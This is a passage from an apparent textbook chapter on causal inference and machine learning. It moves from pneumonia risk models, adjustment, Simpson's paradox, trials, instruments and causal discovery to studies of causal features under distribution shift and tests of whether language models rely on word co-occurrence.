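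The Pittsburgh researchers considered neural networks, their most accurate models, too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight and change it. They could have repaired the networks too, for instance by retraining them without asthmatics, but they worried that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women who had received aggressive treatment. Choosing logistic regression may have reduced accuracy only slightly. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods and found that the death rates among patients predicted to survive differed by less than one percentage point.

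Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that adds up a separate, visible curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It too predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and it did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that early or aggressive care explains these patterns as well. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions.

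### The do-operator and the adjustment formula

Doctors treating pneumonia want to know what would happen if they chose a given treatment. The *do-operator*, used earlier for the toy population of people who exercise, expresses this. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody sets X to x in every case and the other causes of Y work as before. In a *causal graph*, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, do(X = x) deletes every arrow into X.

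Suppose the invented hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, half of them severe cases. Doctors give a new drug to 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones.

| | Treated patients | Deaths | Untreated patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Treated patients die more often, but severity is a confounder, because it affects both who gets the drug and who dies. If severity is the only confounder, the *adjustment formula* removes its influence:

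P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here Z is severity. The formula rests on two facts. Giving everyone the drug doesn't change how ill they were on arrival, so the severe and mild groups keep their original sizes. And within each group, treated and untreated patients are comparable, so the observed death rates show what the drug does. The results are

P(death | do(treated)) = 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.175

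P(death | do(untreated)) = 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25

After adjusting for severity (Z), the drug reduces the death rate from 25 to 17.5 per cent. The raw comparison averages the same four death rates, but weights them by P(Z = z | X = x), the share of patients at each severity within the treated or untreated group, instead of P(Z = z), the share among all patients. These weights differ because four in five treated patients are severely ill, compared with one in five untreated patients.

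Both sets of figures are correct but have different uses. An insurer who knows only that a patient received the drug should expect a 25 per cent risk of death. A doctor deciding whether to give the drug should use the adjusted figures.

### Simpson's paradox

In the drug table, treated patients do better than untreated ones among both severe and mild cases, but worse overall. This reversal is called *Simpson's paradox*. The table doesn't show whether to judge the drug by the separate groups or by the total.

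To see why, suppose the numbers are the same, but a coin toss decided who got the drug and "severe" refers to a complication that appeared a week later. The drug caused the complication, so 80 per cent of treated patients had it, compared with 20 per cent of untreated patients. The overall death rates now correctly show the drug's effect, which is to raise the death rate from 16 to 25 per cent. Adjusting for the complication would hide this harm, because the complication is one of the ways the drug kills people.

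The asthma figures contain the same reversal. Asthmatics die more often than other patients both with intensive care (5 per cent against 4) and without it (30 against 12), but less often overall. Asthma is part of the reason patients get intensive care, so the overall rates show how asthmatics fare under current practice, while the separate rates show how they fare at a fixed level of care.

### Why observations alone do not settle the matter

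The two drug stories produce the same records but lead to opposite conclusions. The direction of a single causal link is ambiguous in the same way. Swapping the two sides of a rule leaves its lift unchanged, and any joint distribution of two variables is consistent with either one causing the other.

A third variable sometimes helps. At the invented hospital, the marker and the opacity are independent given pneumonia. Three causal graphs imply this:

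- marker ← pneumonia → opacity
- marker → pneumonia → opacity
- marker ← pneumonia ← opacity

All three graphs fit the records equally well, but they imply different effects of an intervention. If the second graph were correct, printing no markers would reduce pneumonia from 50 to 10 per cent of patients, the rate among unmarked scans. Under the other two, it would change nothing. We reject the second graph because we know how scanners work. The data do rule out a fourth graph, marker → pneumonia ← opacity, because it would make the marker and the opacity independent across all patients, but in the records they are not.

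Fokoué sets out the three levels of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished:

1. *Association*, P(Y | X = x). How often do treated patients die?
2. *Intervention*, P(Y | do(X = x)). How often would patients die if doctors treated them all?
3. *Counterfactuals*, P(Yₓ | X = x′, Y = y′). Would this untreated patient, who died, have survived with treatment?

Data sometimes don't contain the answer to a question, as Athey notes. The *causal hierarchy theorem*, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, states that for almost all causal models, complete information about one level of the causal hierarchy does not answer every question at the next level. Exceptions exist, but a causal model drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

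Even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Suppose a trial shows that 25 per cent of untreated patients die and 17.5 per cent of treated patients do. The drug might save 7.5 patients in 100 and harm nobody, or it might save all 25 who would have died and kill 17.5 others. The chance that an untreated patient who died would have survived with the drug could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 100 per cent.

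Causal conclusions from records are still possible with an added assumption, such as the adjustment formula's assumption that severity was the only confounder.

### Randomised trials

A *randomised trial* makes that assumption unnecessary. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, neither severity nor any unrecorded confounder can influence the choice. With 500 patients in each group, about half of each group will be severe cases, so the expected death rates of 17.5 and 25 per cent can be compared without adjustment. The margin of error on the 7.5-point difference is about 5 points.

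Randomisation balances the groups only at the start. The comparison can still go wrong if many patients drop out, if some in the untreated group obtain the drug anyway, or if treating one person affects another, as vaccination does.

The drug's average effect may also differ in other hospitals. It prevents 10 deaths per 100 severe cases and 5 per 100 mild ones, so it would prevent 7.5 per 100 patients where half the cases are severe, but only 6 per 100 where 20 per cent are.

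Many trials are impractical or unethical. Athey's example is randomly raising and lowering the minimum wage in different places. Nobody could justify keeping asthmatics out of intensive care to measure how many die. But researchers could randomise something less dangerous, such as whether doctors see a model's advice, and let the doctors overrule it. Cooper and colleagues wanted their pneumonia models carefully validated, preferably in randomised trials, before anyone relied on them to choose patients for home treatment.

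### What adjustment assumes

Adjustment needs no experiment, but it requires accurate records of every important confounder. Suppose staff at the invented hospital record the wrong severity for one patient in five, at random. Adjusting for the recorded severity gives death rates of 23.0 per cent with the drug and 18.4 per cent without it. The drug still appears harmful, even though the analyst adjusted for the right variable.

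The records must also include both treated and untreated patients at every level of the confounder. If doctors gave the drug to every severe patient, the records would contain no data on how severe patients do without it. A model could still estimate this, but only by extrapolating from mild cases.

Adjusting for more variables doesn't always help. Adjusting for a consequence of treatment can be misleading, as the complication in the second drug story shows. Adjusting for a common effect of two variables can also create a correlation between them, as hospital admission did for two unrelated diseases.

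When there are hundreds of possible confounders, machine learning can help adjust for them. One method, *double machine learning*, trains one model to predict the treatment from the confounders and another to predict the outcome from them. It then subtracts each prediction from the actual value and measures how the leftover variation in the outcome depends on the leftover variation in the treatment. To limit the effect of overfitting, each model makes predictions only for cases it was not trained on.

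In the drug example, the first model predicts an 80 per cent chance of treatment for severe patients and 20 per cent for mild ones. The second predicts death rates of 32 and 9 per cent. The leftovers from the two models give an effect of −7.5 percentage points, which matches the result from the adjustment formula. Fokoué reports that the estimate can be precise even if both models learn fairly slowly, provided that the product of their errors shrinks fast enough as the data grow. Double machine learning still assumes that the records include every confounder.

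### Natural experiments

Sometimes an event outside the researchers' control changes who gets treated for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose an extra nurse works at the hospital on randomly chosen days, and the doctors treat 60 per cent of patients on those days and 40 per cent on others. The nurse's presence is an *instrument*. With Z for the instrument, D for the treatment and Y for the outcome, the estimated effect is

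Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

where Cov is the covariance. For a yes-or-no instrument, this is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in treatment. If the death rate is 1.5 points lower on days with the extra nurse, the estimated effect is −1.5/0.2 = −7.5 points. It applies to patients whose treatment depended on the nurse. If they were mostly severe cases, the figure would be closer to −10.

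This estimate can be made without records of severity, but it assumes that the nurse's presence affects deaths only through the drug. If the nurse also prevents one death per 100 patients by noticing problems sooner, the difference grows to 2.5 points and the estimate becomes −12.5. Dividing by 0.2 makes any such error five times as large. It also increases the amount of data needed, so reducing the margin of error to 1.5 points takes about 11,000 patients.

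A strict cut-off can also help show whether one thing causes another. If doctors give a drug to everyone who scores at least 20 on a test, patients who score 19 and 21 should be similar except for the treatment, so comparing their outcomes can show the drug's effect. Researchers call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

Some jumps are less informative. In the pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues, risk rose abruptly at about age 67 and again at about 86. They suggest that retirement may explain the first jump. The second may occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, they suggest, though the jump could also be an artefact of the model. Retirement can change people's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor all at once, so the jump at 67 could not show which of these mattered.

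### Searching for a causal graph

The methods above estimate one suspected effect. *Causal discovery* tries to find the arrows themselves from patterns of independence. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are independent, or become independent once some set of other variables is held fixed.
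3. Look for unlinked variables A and C that both have a link to B. If holding B fixed was not part of what made A and C independent, draw A → B ← C.
4. Add any arrows that follow from these without creating a loop or another pattern of that kind. Leave the remaining links without arrows.

On data from the whole town, PC correctly draws arrows from the two unrelated diseases in an earlier example to hospital admission, because the diseases are independent of each other but both correlate with admission. For the marker, pneumonia and the opacity, PC removes the link between marker and opacity but leaves the other two links without arrows, because the three remaining graphs imply the same independences. An analyst can add the arrows using background knowledge, such as that patients fall ill before their scans.

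PC assumes that no hidden variable causes two of the recorded ones. It also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only because of the graph's structure, not because two effects cancel out. The asthma example comes close to breaking this assumption. If 78.4 per cent of asthmatics received intensive care instead of 90 per cent, they would die at the same overall rate as everyone else, 10.4 per cent. PC would then find asthma and death independent and delete the link between them, although asthma would still raise the risk of death at either level of care.

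Cooper and colleagues, including Spirtes and Glymour, tried PC on the pneumonia records. Some of the graphs indicated hidden variables, so the researchers could not turn them into complete models. They instead used PC to select nine features for logistic regression, which was enough to forecast deaths. Equivalent graphs are interchangeable for that purpose, as the researchers note, but they are not interchangeable for predicting the effect of a treatment.

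### Comparing settings

Differences between hospitals make prediction harder, but they can help identify causes. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed *invariant causal prediction* in 2016. For every set of features, including the empty set, the method tests whether the label depends on those features in the same way in every setting. It reports only the features that belong to all the sets that pass.

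Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of severe and mild pneumonia but does not use the drug. The label is now whether the patient died.

| Features held fixed | Death rate at first hospital | Death rate at second hospital | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 25% | No |
| Treatment | 16% of untreated patients | 25% of untreated patients | No |
| Severity | 32% of severe, 9% of mild | 40% of severe, 10% of mild | No |
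| Both | 40% of severe untreated, 10% of mild untreated | The same | Yes |

Only the set with both features passes, so the method reports treatment and severity as causes of death. The full set of direct causes should always pass, so a feature found in every passing set must be one of them. A set that includes a stable symptom might also pass, but the method would not report the symptom, because the true causes pass without it.

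This reasoning fails if the records omit an important cause, or if the hospitals differ in something that directly affects deaths. For example, better nursing at the second hospital would make even the correct set of features fail the test. Invariant risk minimisation grew out of the same idea but does not test each set of features.

The settings also have to differ enough. In this example, fewer than 700 patients from each hospital are enough to bring the margin of error below the 4.5-point gap in overall death rates. If the second hospital instead gave the drug to a random half of its patients, its death rate would be 21.25 per cent, and bringing the margin of error below the smaller gap would take about 22,500 patients from each hospital. With far fewer, the empty set would usually pass, and the method would report no causes.

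## Deciding whether to predict from causal features only

In tests on 16 real prediction tasks, models limited to causal features made worse forecasts than models that used all features, even in new settings. Using only causal features is still the safest choice under certain conditions. A hospital that only wants forecasts might train its model on just the causes of a disease in the hope that the forecasts will hold everywhere, because invariant causal prediction finds causes by looking for relations that hold in every setting.

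### The worst-case argument

Let C stand for the direct causes of the label Y, and X for the other features. For each combination of causes c, the *causal predictor* gives the average label that would result from setting the causes to c:

f_causal(c) = E[Y | do(C = c)]

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, restate a known result about this predictor for squared error. Among all rules f, including those that use X, it solves

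minimise sup_P E_P[(Y − f(C, X))²] over all f

Here P ranges over the possible settings, E_P is the average in setting P, and sup takes the worst case over all of them. A rule that minimises the maximum error in this way is called *minimax*. The result needs four assumptions:

- The mechanism that produces the label from its causes is the same in every setting.
- The features include all the direct causes.
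- Settings differ only through interventions on the features, which can be of any size.
- Everything else that influences the label adds random noise unrelated to the causes.

To see why it holds, let the noise have mean zero and variance σ². If an intervention sets the features to c and x, the label is f_causal(c) plus noise, because X has no effect on the label. The causal predictor's average squared error is σ² for any c and x. A rule f that makes a different prediction at c and x has an average squared error of σ² + (f_causal(c) − f(c, x))² there. So no rule has a worst-case error below σ², and every rule that differs from the causal predictor has a larger error than it under at least one intervention.

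In the earlier drug example, the death rate for each combination of treatment and severity was the same at both hospitals. A model using those two causes would therefore still be correct at the hospital that doesn't use the drug. But better nursing there would change the mechanism, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the worst setting. If real settings differ mildly, another rule may predict better in all of them.

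### When a shortcut is worth the risk

The invented hospital's scanner marker shows how large a shift has to be before a shortcut makes predictions less accurate. The fitted model is right whenever the marker agrees with the disease, while a model based on opacity alone is right for 80 per cent of patients if opacities are as informative as before. The fitted model is therefore more accurate as long as the marker agrees with the disease in more than 80 per cent of new patients. Its accuracy is ten percentage points higher than the opacity model's if a new hospital uses the marker as the first one did, but 30 points lower if the marker appears at random and 70 points lower if it is reversed.

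If the new hospital uses the marker either as before or at random, the marker improves expected accuracy only if the chance that it is used as before is above 75 per cent. If the hospital uses it either as before or in reverse, that chance has to be above 87.5 per cent.

A model with high average accuracy can also fail at a single hospital. Suppose a developer supplies ten hospitals of equal size. Nine use the marker as before, and one uses it at random. The marker-based model is right for 86 per cent of all patients, six points more than the model based on opacity, but at the tenth hospital it does no better than chance.

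Neither of these models is causal, because the opacity is an effect of pneumonia. A model limited to causes could use nothing in the hospital's table and would be right half the time. Its accuracy wouldn't change if a hospital printed pale patches on scans at random, but that is unlikely to happen. A policy of using only causes would discard the opacity along with the marker, even though a feature can be stable without being a cause.

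### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help under the shifts that occur in practice. They assembled 16 tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, with natural differences between the training and test settings. In the diabetes task, for example, the training and test data came from people of different races.

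They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. For diabetes, these features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of *arguably causal* features also included those that plausibly affect the label, or that both affect it and are affected by it. Diet is in this wider set because it influences the risk of diabetes, but people may also change their diet after a diagnosis. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as *anti-causal*, meaning that the label affects them.

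| Task | All features | Arguably causal, including causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for their main results, using ensembles of decision trees, neural networks, Group DRO, IRM and other methods. They chose the version of each model that was most accurate in the familiar settings.

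On all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both familiar and new settings, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features were also more accurate every time than models with only the strictly causal ones. On seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

Using all the features did not make accuracy fall further in the new setting, either, and on seven tasks it fell significantly less than with causal features. The causal models had a smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, where they always predicted the most common label. A small drop in accuracy is therefore not enough reason to choose a model, because changes in the inputs don't affect a model that ignores them.

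Later work gives an idea of the size of the differences. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used the same sorting on eight of the tasks. These are their average accuracies for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees:

| Features | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% |
| Arguably causal, including causal | 84.8% | 76.7% |
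| All | 85.2% | 77.0% |

In new settings, the arguably causal features account for 6.8 of the 7.1 points gained. A strict policy therefore loses points mostly by leaving out features that may well be causes. With three of the five methods Reddy and colleagues tried, the arguably causal features did better than all features in new settings, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random choices of training options instead of tuning each model, which may be why their results favour the full set less consistently than Nastl and Hardt's.

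Five of the 16 tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt considered anti-causal, meaning that they were effects of the label. Adding these features to the causal ones also improved accuracy in new settings on all five tasks. Used alone, the anti-causal features predicted no better in familiar settings than always giving the same answer, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in new settings.

Methods designed to find causal or invariant relations did not help. On the eight tasks with enough training settings, IRM and four related methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in only one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm did so in four of 14. For unemployment, the causes PC returned included the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more likely a result of unemployment.

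Nastl and Hardt accept that they probably misclassified some features, so they repeated the comparison after removing single features from the causal set and adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random sets of features per task. The only exception came from predicting whether students answer exercises correctly. Leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new settings, but that skill almost certainly affects the answer, so the exception doesn't support using only causal features.

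They question whether the minimax result's assumptions hold in data of this kind, but do not claim to have refuted it. They also note that images or other tables might give different results. One of the two tasks they suggest as more promising is predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, where the asthma rule would be dangerous.

They also offer a partial explanation, which is that the best classifier in one setting is the best in all of them if each setting is a reweighted version of the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, as in covariate shift, but it can fail if the weights depend on the label, as when pneumonia becomes so rare that even patients with an opacity probably don't have it.

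### When the records omit a cause

Another explanation is that real records rarely satisfy the assumption that the features include every cause. When a cause is missing, a non-causal feature can act as a *proxy*, meaning that it carries information about that cause.

Zuo and Wang illustrate this with a label Y that has a hidden cause U and a recorded cause C. There is also a recorded proxy X:

Y = U + C + noise

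X = U − C + noise

Suppose U, C and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from C alone is C, and its average squared error is 2, of which 1 comes from U and 1 from the noise. The best prediction from both features is 1.5C + 0.5X, and its error is 1.5. A developer who fits both rules in this setting and then uses them in others would get the following errors.

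| Change in the new setting | Error with C alone | Error with C and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of U rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Variance of U rises by 4 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Variance of the noise in X rises by 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

The mechanism that produces Y stays the same throughout, but the rule based on the recorded cause predicts badly when the hidden cause, U, changes. Including the proxy reduces the error because the proxy changes along with U. The proxy makes predictions worse only when something disturbs the proxy itself, and in this example the added noise must have a variance above 2.

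Reddy and colleagues study the related case of a hidden confounder, which affects both the label and the recorded features. When its distribution changes between settings, the mix of features, the frequency of the label and the relation between them can all change. In one of their simulations, the label rises with a feature within every setting. But the confounder's average differs between settings, so a model fitted to the pooled data predicts lower labels for higher values of the feature, as in Simpson's paradox. IRM and Group DRO made a similar mistake. Giving the model summary statistics for each setting, such as the feature's average, corrected the direction, and adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

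The evidence from simulations that hidden confounders can produce this pattern is stronger than the evidence from measurements that they did so in real data. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much information the setting adds about the label once the features are known. For a yes-or-no label, this can't exceed 1 bit, but their estimate for diabetes is 2.13 bits, and their estimates for six of the other seven tasks are also impossible. Their proof that models should learn relations specific to each setting relies on two inequalities that can both hold only if they are equalities, so it covers only a special case.

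### Choosing features for each setting

If the value of a proxy depends on the shift, a model could decide whether to use it after seeing the new setting. Zuo and Wang propose a method that does this without any labels from the new setting:

1. Fit a separate model for each set of features, using the pooled data from all training settings.
2. Measure the error of every model in each training setting.
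3. Summarise the features in each setting, for instance by their variances and correlations, and learn which summaries go with which model having the lowest error.
4. In the new setting, compute the same summary from unlabelled cases and use the model it points to.

The method was tested on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each of 730 days treated as a setting and four weather features used for prediction. Its average squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for a linear model that always used all four features. Invariant causal prediction found no invariant set of features, so it predicted the same value for every hour and had an error of 47.4. A model that kept all the features but adjusted their weights to each day's summary had the lowest error, 30.4. On census data, where the settings were American states and the label was income, the gains from choosing features were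 small compared with the variation between tests.

Methods that use only unlabelled cases cannot tell some shifts apart. In the table above, raising the variance of U by 4 and raising the noise in X by 4 produce identical distributions of C and X, but the proxy is valuable after the first change and harmful after the second. Distinguishing the two changes requires labels from the new setting or knowledge of what changed.

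### Causes as a guide

Developers can also use causal knowledge without excluding any features. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds new features from existing ones, for example by multiplying two columns. The program estimates a causal graph, divides the features into direct causes, indirect causes and others, and tries combinations of likely causes more often. The other features remain available, and the program keeps a combination only if it improves predictions on validation data.

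Malarkkan and colleagues compared CAFE with the original features and with GRFG, a similar program without causal guidance, under three shifts in American census data. The table gives F1 scores before and after each shift. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

| Label and shift | Original features | GRFG | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
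| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.39 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

CAFE's score fell the least under every shift and was the highest afterward. This is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's results, because CAFE does not restrict the model to causes. The graph is only an estimate from observed data, so some of its "causes" may not be real causes.

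CAFE's advantage also depends on how the data change. In tests on other data, adding moderate noise to the features reduced CAFE's performance by 12.8 per cent and GRFG's by 31.8 per cent. In simulations, CAFE's lead over GRFG shrank from 4.3 per cent with one hidden cause to 1.2 per cent with three. CAFE's advantage disappeared when the researchers strongly changed how the causes produce the label.

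### What a fully adaptable model has to know

A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) may seem to contradict the finding that causal features predict worse. It concerns an *agent*, meaning any system that makes decisions to achieve a high score, including a model that predicts a diagnosis. The agent receives a description of how its setting has changed and has to decide well without retraining.

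The changes are *local interventions*, each of which alters a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to a value or adding a constant. Suppose the agent makes the best possible decision after every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Richens and Everitt prove that its decisions are then enough to reconstruct the causal graph, with its probabilities, for all the variables that influence the agent's score. If the agent falls slightly short of the best score, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after these interventions.

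The invented hospital shows how decisions can reveal the direction of causation. Suppose a fault puts a pale patch on every scan. Pneumonia causes opacities, so the patch gives no information about the patient, and the right probability of pneumonia is the overall rate, 50 per cent. If opacities caused pneumonia instead, it would be 80 per cent.

Even if a model outputs only yes or no, an examiner can find out which of these it assumes by adding to its input that doctors have cured a random share p of the patients. A model that assumes 80 per cent should predict pneumonia until p reaches 37.5 per cent, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. A model that assumes 50 per cent should switch to "no pneumonia" as soon as p is above zero. The proof uses switching points like these to recover the whole graph.

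The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score, and that the best decision depends on the setting. Under these assumptions, it holds for almost all problems, and the only exceptions have finely tuned probabilities. It does not show that training will produce an agent that adapts this well. If the training data can't reveal the causal graph, no method can learn to do so from that data.

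Nastl and Hardt's results are consistent with the theorem. Their models faced a few natural shifts, such as a change of state or population, whereas the theorem requires good decisions after interventions on every relevant variable. A model can do well under those shifts without being able to predict the effects of the other interventions.

Someone who knows the causal graph can still use effects as inputs, as well as causes. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already been treated. To assess them correctly, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. The doctor can then keep using symptoms, which are effects, and discount those that the treatment has altered.

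### Choosing the features

For a forecast, the choice of features depends mainly on what could change before the model reaches its new setting.

| What may change | Features to use |
|---|---|
| How common each kind of case is, with the same risk for each kind | All |
| A cause that nobody records, while its proxies still reflect it | All, including the proxies |
| How people produce or record a particular feature | All except that one |
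| Any feature, by any amount, with every cause recorded and the mechanism unchanged | Causes only |
| The mechanism that produces the label | No choice is safe without new labels |

A hospital can apply this as follows:

1. For each feature, write down why it occurs with the disease and what could change that in the new setting.
2. Train one model on all the features that will be available when it makes predictions, and another without the features that seem likely to change.
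3. If the new setting can supply diagnoses, test both models on the same patients. With 200 patients, the margin of error on a ten-point difference like the one between marker and opacity is about 7 points.
4. If it can't, estimate what the doubtful features would gain if nothing changed and what they would lose if something did. Weigh the two by their probabilities and by the harm that each kind of mistake causes.
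5. Leave the doubtful features out if the worst plausible result is unacceptable, even when the average favours keeping them.

Monitoring affects the calculation in step 4 because it limits how long a failure lasts. If the marker becomes random and the hospital notices after a month, it loses 30 points of accuracy for that month, and it takes three months of the ten-point gain to offset the loss. If nobody checks for a year, offsetting the loss takes three years. Even a month may be too long if the extra mistakes include sending home patients with untreated pneumonia.

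## Testing language models for rules taken from word co-occurrence

Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of documents. The label is the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the features are the text before it. People then ask the model about medicine, arithmetic, or cause and effect. A correct answer may come from a general method or from words that often appeared together in the training text, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

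### From next tokens to conditional probabilities

At each position in the text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the phrase "the patient has a fever and a" occurs 100 times, followed by "cough" 60 times, "rash" 30 times and "headache" 10 times. The average loss is lowest if the model predicts these words with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Next-token training therefore estimates conditional probabilities, and 0.6 is the confidence of the association rule "this phrase ⇒ cough".

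A program could get the same figures by counting. An *infinity-gram model* finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the training text and looks up what followed it. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses one for comparison. But most long passages don't appear in the training text, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples.

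A neural network has no separate entry for each passage. It turns the preceding text into a list of numbers, h, and gives each possible next token j a score, wⱼ · h (multiply the two lists item by item and add up the products). As in logistic regression, training changes wⱼ in proportion to the remaining error times the input. After a step of size η on passage A, the token's score following a different passage B changes by

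η × (yⱼ − pⱼ) × (h_A · h_B)

where yⱼ is 1 if j was the token that came next after A, and 0 otherwise. In a table of counts, this change would be zero for any two different passages. In a network, "the patient has a fever and a" and "the child has a temperature and a" can have similar lists. If each list has length 1 and their product is 0.9, a full-size step on the first phrase (with p = 0.6 for "cough") raises the score of "cough" by 0.4 there and by 0.36 after the second phrase. Training also changes how the network computes h, so it can learn intermediate steps, such as carrying a digit, that help with many texts.

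Shared weights make general procedures possible but don't guarantee them. Simplicity bias could favour a general procedure, which may be simpler than thousands of stored answers, or a single word association, which is simpler still. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that next-word training would affect models' performance even on tasks with one definite answer. They expected models to do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal complexity, and worse when the right answer is improbable text.

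### Does accuracy follow frequency?

Someone who has learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24, however often each number appears in print. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether this holds for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights whose training text is public. They counted how often whole numbers appear in that text, chose common ones below 100, and paired each with every number from 1 to 50 to make 5,000 multiplication questions, such as "What is 23 times 18?" They showed the model a few solved examples before each question and ran the test with five random sets of examples. They then compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

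With two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9 per cent of the multiplications right, and the accuracy gap between the two tenths was 77.6 percentage points. When the researchers sorted the questions by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer, the gap grew to 89.9 points. GPT-J got 88.2 per cent of the additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points for the first number. The gap was very small for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

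Difficulty may be a confounder, because common numbers tend to be small or round and therefore easier to multiply. But difficulty is a less convincing explanation for the gap of more than 20 points between 24 and 23. GPT-J's arithmetic is an old result, but the same test still finds an effect when models have to recall facts. According to *LMEnt* (2025), the number of passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer predicts accuracy better than the subject's popularity does.

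Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. They had no access to the training data, so they used the number of publications on each topic as a stand-in for its frequency. For 16 models of known size, they fitted

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

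where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of publications and σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a total into a probability. Making a model ten times larger thus improved its references about as much as choosing a topic with 1,600 times as many publications. The two variables explained 60 per cent of the variation in quality.

Across all 24 topics, the quality of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, was almost unrelated to topic frequency (a rank correlation of 0.02, against a median of 0.55 for the 38 models). It scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32, but these two topics exaggerate the trend for this model. A topic with 32 publications is also harder because a correct list of ten must include nearly a third of everything written on it.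 Comparing models on the same topics partly avoids this problem. The references that a Llama model with 8 billion weights recalled correctly were mostly to heavily cited works, with a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for a version with 405 billion.

### Does rewording change the answer?

A second test changes a problem's wording, names or numbers but keeps the reasoning it requires. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) sets up 677 pairs of school maths problems in which only the characters' names or the format of the numbers differ, as in "$5" and "5 dollars". It counts a *flip* whenever a model solves the original but not the altered version.

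Some flips would happen even if the wording made no systematic difference. If a model solves each version 90 per cent of the time, independently, about 61 of the 677 pairs will flip from right to wrong (0.9 × 0.1 × 677), and about as many will flip from wrong to right. Flips show that the changes made the problems harder for the model only if there is an excess of flips from right to wrong.

Researchers often use GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in a popular set of school problems. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every model it tried did worse on these variants than on the originals. But new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so memorised wording may not explain the whole drop. If a model solves the variants by writing a program, the computer does the arithmetic, but this was the least robust method in *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026). The program can run correctly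 and still give a wrong answer if the model translated the problem into code incorrectly.

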